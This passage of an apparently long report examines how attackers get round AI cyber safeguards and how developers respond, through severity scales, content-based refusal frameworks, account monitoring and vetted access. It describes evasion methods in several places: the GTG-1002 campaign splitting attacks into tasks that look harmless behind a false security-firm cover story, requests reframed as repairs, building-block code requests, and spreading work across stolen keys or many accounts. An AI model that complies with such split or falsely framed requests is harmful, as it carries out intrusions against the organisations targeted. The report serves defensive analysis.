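Mitchell (2026) gives further examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a standard database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

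By the same reasoning, Amazon's report would rate CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything that Fable 5 had done, according to the results Anthropic published. Under this rule, a technique tested only on old flaws will look harmless even if it would also work on new ones, so assessors need to ask what else it makes possible before they accept a CJS-0 rating. Anthropic recognises this danger in its own rules for Fable 5, where it says it does not want a jailbreak to let attackers reliably find types of vulnerability that no other model can identify.

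*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws for nearly two decades. It welcomes the four axes but objects that they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS ratings had a similar weakness, because organisations used them to decide which flaws to repair first although they did not show whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or could reach it.

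The newsletter also questions whether AI companies should own a scale that rates failures of their own products, and prefers an independent standards group. Its author helped found one such project, but the concern still applies to the Amazon case. Anthropic drafted the scale while defending its model, and the axis where it had the best evidence can alone end the assessment. Amazon's part in the drafting offers some protection against bias in Anthropic's favor, since Amazon's researchers reported the bypass, but Amazon also sells access to Fable 5.

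### Vulnerability discovery becomes a permitted use

Anthropic relaxed the restriction central to the case within three months of the suspension. In September, it announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the new public model could look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. According to the system card, all users can search source code for vulnerabilities, as they already could with Claude Opus 5. Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and finding flaws in compiled programs still go to Opus models.

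Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect the new cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session than the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of that reduction comes from rule changes that permit some requests that were previously blocked, so not all of it reflects the classifier getting better at recognising harmless work. The safeguards on Fable 5.1 are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

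The change fits Moussouris's argument that finding flaws is normal defensive work, which is also the reason Anthropic gave. It also fits the severity scale, under which restricting discovery protects less as other models become able to find the same flaws. Anthropic did not say that Amazon's report had prompted the change.

By then, the company was using the severity scale in its own safety reporting, where it stated that testers had found nothing at the scale's top level. Under the September rules, the public model should accept the request that Fable 5 refused in Amazon's test, which was to review source code for security issues, although a classifier may still block it because of the wide safety margin.

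## Observed attacks, and restrictions based on content, history and identity

Amazon's researchers were testing a safeguard, but people attacking real systems have also got AI models to help them. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on the cases they detect. In several of these cases, the attackers presented harmful work as legitimate or split it into parts that each looked harmless.

### What developers have caught

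The best-documented case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

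The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, which did not see the wider purpose. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". This is another case of permitted parts forming a forbidden whole, but here software assembled the parts, which included actions as well as answers.

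The sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. According to the company, the cover story had worked long enough for the group to launch its attacks.

A malware developer whom OpenAI caught earlier that year was more careful. According to OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), the Russian-speaking developer used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. OpenAI still detected and banned the accounts.

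OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes another Russian-speaking operator who, by contrast, used a few accounts and kept returning to the same code. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious programs, so the operator asked for "building-block code" and probably assembled it elsewhere. The report also covers a Korean-language group and a Chinese-language group. All three asked ChatGPT to debug or revise code, so repair, the type of task in Amazon's test, is also a normal part of real misuse.

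OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given these users abilities they could not have got from public sources. Anthropic was far more worried a year later. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would, until recently, have required a team of skilled operators. Models improved a great deal between the two reports, but the companies also measured different things. OpenAI asked whether the model had supplied anything new, while Anthropic also considered how much faster and more widely an attacker could work. Dividing an attack into ordinary tasks may therefore add a great deal by Anthropic's measure even if it adds nothing by OpenAI's.

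These reports cover only attacks that developers detected, so they cannot show how often divided requests succeed or how many attackers use them. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, so the reported cases are not a random sample of detected attacks.

The largest published set has the same limits. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting those with enough detail to classify. They rated 33% of the accounts medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. They believe attackers are moving towards more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

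None of the hacking cases in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models, and Anthropic points to the safeguards on those models. But the report covers nine months, and Fable 5 had been public for less than three of them, even counting the time it was suspended. Attackers could also use older Claude models with weaker safeguards, so few may have needed to try Fable or Mythos.

### Judging what an answer would contribute

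If attackers lie about their purpose, a developer can ignore the stated purpose and consider what the model would do. In February 2026, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, proposed a way to do this. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) rates each request on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it estimates | Range |
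|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied fully | None to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were hostile | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would show | Non-expert to ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible to essential |
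| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Almost never to routinely |

The value to an attacker depends on how much the answer raises the chance that an attack succeeds, and on how much harm the attack would do. Linder and colleagues estimate the increase in the chance of success from the model's share of the work and the expertise an attacker would need to do that share alone. The value to defenders depends on the benefit of each answer and on how many people ask for it. Technical complexity also affects the value to defenders, because a small company may not be able to do a difficult task that the model does well.

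Security experts developed the dimensions by rating a set of requests, looking for pairs with identical ratings that seemed to deserve different treatment, and adding or changing dimensions to separate them. One pair consists of requests for how to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a piece of network equipment. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, puts both in the same class, so a restriction based on the technique would have to treat them alike. The experts rated the Windows request lower for risk and expertise and higher for legitimate use, because administrators routinely make it.

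Linder and colleagues illustrate the first dimension with four requests about the same private code. The last column of the table applies Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 to these requests. The classifications in that column are inferred from the rules, and Anthropic did not make them.

| Request | Offensive contribution | Probable category under the Fable 5 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Find syntax errors and unused imports | None or almost none | Benign |
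| Find common types of web vulnerability | Minimal | Low-risk dual use if other models could find them, otherwise high-risk |
| Find them and write exploits | Meaningful | High-risk dual use |
| Find them, write exploits, and find and attack other systems | Full or near-full | High-risk dual use or prohibited |

All four requests begin with a scan of the same code, so the subject hardly changes. The contribution rises because the model does more of the attacker's work. The other dimensions help separate the middle two requests. Writing an exploit takes more expertise than reporting a flaw, and fewer honest users ask for it, but an exploit can also help defenders test whether a repair works. The last request offers defenders little, since it involves attacking systems that may belong to other people.

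The paper also describes a repair version in which the model scans the code and proposes fixes. Linder and colleagues rate this as "quite common" among defenders, which is a reason to allow it. Their framework would therefore allow much of the work Fable 5 did for Amazon, without treating the word "fix" as decisive.

Current models can be much less consistent. In one test, Linder and colleagues sent three leading models, which they do not name, two requests to collect files likely to contain secrets from a company's cloud storage and then delete the access logs. The requests differed only in their introductions, but all three models refused one and complied with the other. The paper refers to an explicitly malicious introduction, so the models seem to have reacted to the stated purpose rather than the actions. The experts judged that the request would contribute meaningfully to an attack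 and had limited defensive benefit, so the models' compliance is the worrying result.

One pair of requests cannot show how often this happens, but it adds to the evidence that stated purpose is a poor guide. The study of student defenders found evidence of this in the opposite direction, with claims of authorisation associated with more refusals. Ignoring purpose altogether would still go too far. Although anyone can falsely claim a good purpose, an openly malicious introduction is useful evidence because few honest users would write one.

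Anthropic weighs the same two interests less formally in its four categories. It prohibits activities that offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, such as building ransomware. It also prohibits some techniques that it acknowledges defenders regularly use, including ways of avoiding detection, because they appear so often in real attacks. The company expects to block high-risk dual use on Fable 5 only until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

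In principle, a rule that allows the repair of known flaws but blocks the discovery of hard-to-find ones can't be avoided by asking for a repair instead of a search, because the model has to find an unknown flaw before it can repair it. In practice, the classifier has to judge how hard a flaw was to find, which changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Since September, Anthropic has avoided part of this problem by letting the public model search source code for flaws.

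A content-based restriction should withstand false cover stories and requests that merely rename the task. It could also withstand repair, completion and reconstruction tasks if the system enforcing it can predict what the answer will contain. That is difficult when a user asks a model to fix whatever is wrong with a piece of code, because the fix isn't known until the model has read the code. An exchange classifier has an advantage here because it also sees the answer.

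Linder and colleagues' framework fails against the method GTG-1002 used, which was to split an attack into small tasks. If an attack is split into 50 equal tasks, the contribution of each may be rated as minimal. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their framework as necessary but not sufficient.

The approach needs only the current exchange, so it takes little time and intrudes little on privacy. The burden falls on defenders, and its size depends on how strict the developer's policy is. The strictest of three sample policies in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Under that policy, a model would refuse to suggest a more secure configuration for a company's domain-name settings, because the experts rated the request's offensive risk as medium, even though they judged that it would contribute almost nothing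 to an attack and offer significant benefit. A more permissive policy that uses all five dimensions would allow the request.

Nobody has yet shown that a classifier can apply the framework reliably. Experts rated the requests by hand and sometimes disagreed about how much expertise a task required. Linder and colleagues consider the ratings of legitimate frequency highly subjective and recommend basing them on real usage data. A useful trial would present the same task as a direct question, a repair and a completion, and check whether a classifier gave all three the same ratings.

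### Watching a session or an account

To detect work that has been split into separate requests, a developer has to consider the requests together. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour because many requests from attackers, such as translating a text or modifying code, are also what ordinary users send. GTG-1002's individual tasks looked legitimate, but its pattern of activity was detectable because it went on for so long.

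Patterns can be hard to recognise. Guru and colleagues found that the median banned account had used Claude for 16 of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. GTG-1002 had used it for 30, but so had dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts had used it for more. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (*r* = 0.27). GTG-1002 stood out for how its software connected the tasks, letting Claude act on the result of one and move to the next. Anthropic is developing ways to detect that kind of coordination.

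The number of techniques could still be useful for detection despite the weak correlation. Guru and colleagues compared banned accounts with one another, and a measure that cannot rank attackers might still separate them from honest users. Checking this would require Anthropic to publish the same counts for a sample of ordinary accounts, including those of professional defenders.

In the ScopeCreep case, a real attacker spread work over many accounts. Sun and colleagues prove that even a perfect observer cannot stop such an attack without blocking honest users, provided that each request looks just like an honest one. Some of the ScopeCreep requests did not meet that condition. In one, the user wanted to debug code that announced each newly infected victim, and in another, to exempt files from antivirus checks. OpenAI credits its large-scale cyber-abuse detection system but does not explain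 what linked the accounts. The case shows that real attackers make mistakes that the theorem assumes they avoid, but not that OpenAI could have caught an attacker who made none.

An attacker can also divide the work between companies, in which case no single company's account history would contain the whole attack. Anthropic notes that it could see only the Claude part of GTG-1002's activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a group that used ChatGPT and asked about automating further work with the Chinese model DeepSeek.

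Sharing information can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI linked an influence campaign that Anthropic had exposed to an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and credited Anthropic's detailed public report. But OpenAI made this link after both companies had acted. To stop an attack in progress, they would have to exchange information about users within hours, and much of it would concern people who turned out to be innocent.

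Stolen accounts also make a customer's history less reliable. Programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' real owners. The attacker's requests therefore became part of a legitimate customer's history. A sudden change in behaviour might reveal the theft, but a software company's normal use may be varied enough to hide it.

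Monitoring for a rare kind of user also produces many false alarms. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and its monitor flags 95% of the attackers and one honest account in a thousand. It will flag 95 attackers and about 1,000 honest users, so only about one flagged account in 12 will belong to an attacker. Banning every flagged account would be unfair to the honest users. If people check the accounts first, the attackers can continue in the meantime, and an agent making two requests a second makes 7,200 in an hour.

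Waiting for more evidence would reduce false alarms but give attackers more time. Anthropic's test of Fable 5 on exploit-writing tasks already showed this delay. A system that judges history is most useful against long projects and helps least when a few answers are enough to do harm.

Judging conversations together intrudes more on users' privacy than judging a single exchange, because the developer has to keep the conversations and connect them. Guru and colleagues summarized and scored each banned account's activity across Claude's chat service, programming tool and API, and also used outside intelligence about attackers. They did this only for accounts already under investigation. Monitoring all users for tasks split into parts would require some record of everyone, though the developer could store short risk scores instead of full conversations.

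The threat reports give no detection or false-positive rates for this kind of monitoring, because they count only the accounts that companies banned, not the attackers they missed or the honest users they investigated by mistake. OpenAI's published results for its GPT-5.6 monitor cover conversations, not how well the company can connect separate accounts. Developers could test monitoring across accounts without revealing their methods by having red-teamers divide agreed tasks across sessions and accounts while defenders do ordinary work on the same service.

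### Deciding who may ask

The remaining approach is to give verified defenders more freedom than the public. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three levels in May 2026, according to the company's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

| Level | Intended users | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Fewer refusals for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches |
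| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group in a limited preview | Fewest refusals, including for authorised penetration testing, with stronger verification and account controls |

OpenAI illustrates the access levels with a user who wants to check that a published flaw has been fixed. The default model declines to write a demonstration exploit, while the same model with Trusted Access writes one. If the user then wants to run the exploit against a live system, the model with Trusted Access refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber proceeds. OpenAI still blocks verified users from work such as stealing credentials or attacking third parties' systems.

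The example also includes the message that unverified users see when a classifier blocks a request, with an invitation to apply for access or "try rephrasing your request" if they think the block is a mistake. Rephrasing is a reasonable way for a legitimate user to correct a false positive, but an attacker would do the same, which is one reason to resolve such cases by checking who is asking.

From June 1, 2026, individual users of OpenAI's most capable and permissive models had to turn on phishing-resistant account security. Organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in systems resisted phishing. OpenAI wants to widen access as it gets better at verifying organisations, limiting the approved uses and detecting misuse.

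Anthropic's equivalent is its Cyber Verification Program. Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic's safeguards block prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware, while the company directs higher-risk dual-use work through the programme so that defenders can continue it. In line with the published categories, verification can allow work that is legitimate only when authorised, but not work that Anthropic considers too harmful for anyone.

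OpenAI expanded its own programme in August with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, at first only to a small number of approved customers. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), a listing in a software directory, an organisation needs Daybreak Red access and separate approval for the model, and its staff must use a central sign-in system that requires more than one proof of identity.

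OpenAI trained the earlier preview, GPT-5.5-Cyber, mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5. By contrast, GPT-6 Cyber solved 48.5% of the tasks in the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, so approving users is not the only protection.

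Whether such a programme withstands a change of task depends on which models the public can use. If a capability exists only in a model that the public cannot reach, an unverified user cannot get it by rewording a request. But if the public has the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an unverified user may get past those safeguards with a repair request. Vetting then gives defenders legitimate access but does not stop attackers from using this method. Most of OpenAI's arrangement in May was of this second kind. GPT-6 Cyber moves some capability out of public reach, but the public model, GPT-6 Astra, is still powerful enough to need strong restrictions.

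Attackers may also try to gain access as someone else. Anthropic reports that some groups have sought restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One, a Russian-speaking criminal group, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The same group had taken over sessions on other online services after the real customers passed identity checks, so a successful check does not prove that the same person is still using the account.

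Better sign-in security makes such theft harder, but it does not by itself protect an API key that a customer has accidentally published. It also does not stop an approved user who turns hostile. Vetted access therefore also needs monitoring, and a developer can look more closely at a few thousand verified professionals than at everyone who uses the public service.

The most obvious drawback is exclusion. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that large companies get a head start, while the independent developers who maintain the open-source software those companies depend on must cope with a flood of newly discovered flaws. The division is less strict than this suggests. O'Shei lists Mozilla, maker of the open-source browser Firefox, among the model's users, and OpenAI offers selected maintainers of critical projects conditional access to a separate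 security tool, along with credits to pay for it. But volunteers whose projects have not been selected still have to rely on the public model.

The price of GPT-6 Cyber may also keep smaller groups out. TrustList puts it at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, well above OpenAI's general GPT-6 models. Applicants also have to give up some privacy to prove who they are, then wait for approval. Someone responding to an attack on an ordinary company may need help that same night, so organisations have to apply before they know whether they will need access.

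Linder and colleagues suggest several levels of verification, from simple registration to a full identity check, with a content-based policy for each. A student who registers might get help finding flaws in practice code, while a request to test an exploit on a live system would require proof of authorisation. They also propose distinguishing advice from action, so that a model could explain a procedure to a user whom it would not allow to run it. This would exclude fewer users, but each additional level gives attackers another boundary to test.

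There is little public information about how well vetting works. Neither OpenAI's May announcement nor the account by Guru and colleagues gives the number of people who applied, the number the companies rejected, how long approval took, or how often a verified user turned out to be an attacker. Rejection rates by type of applicant would show whether independent researchers and small organisations have less access, and OpenAI and Anthropic could publish them without helping anyone get past the checks.
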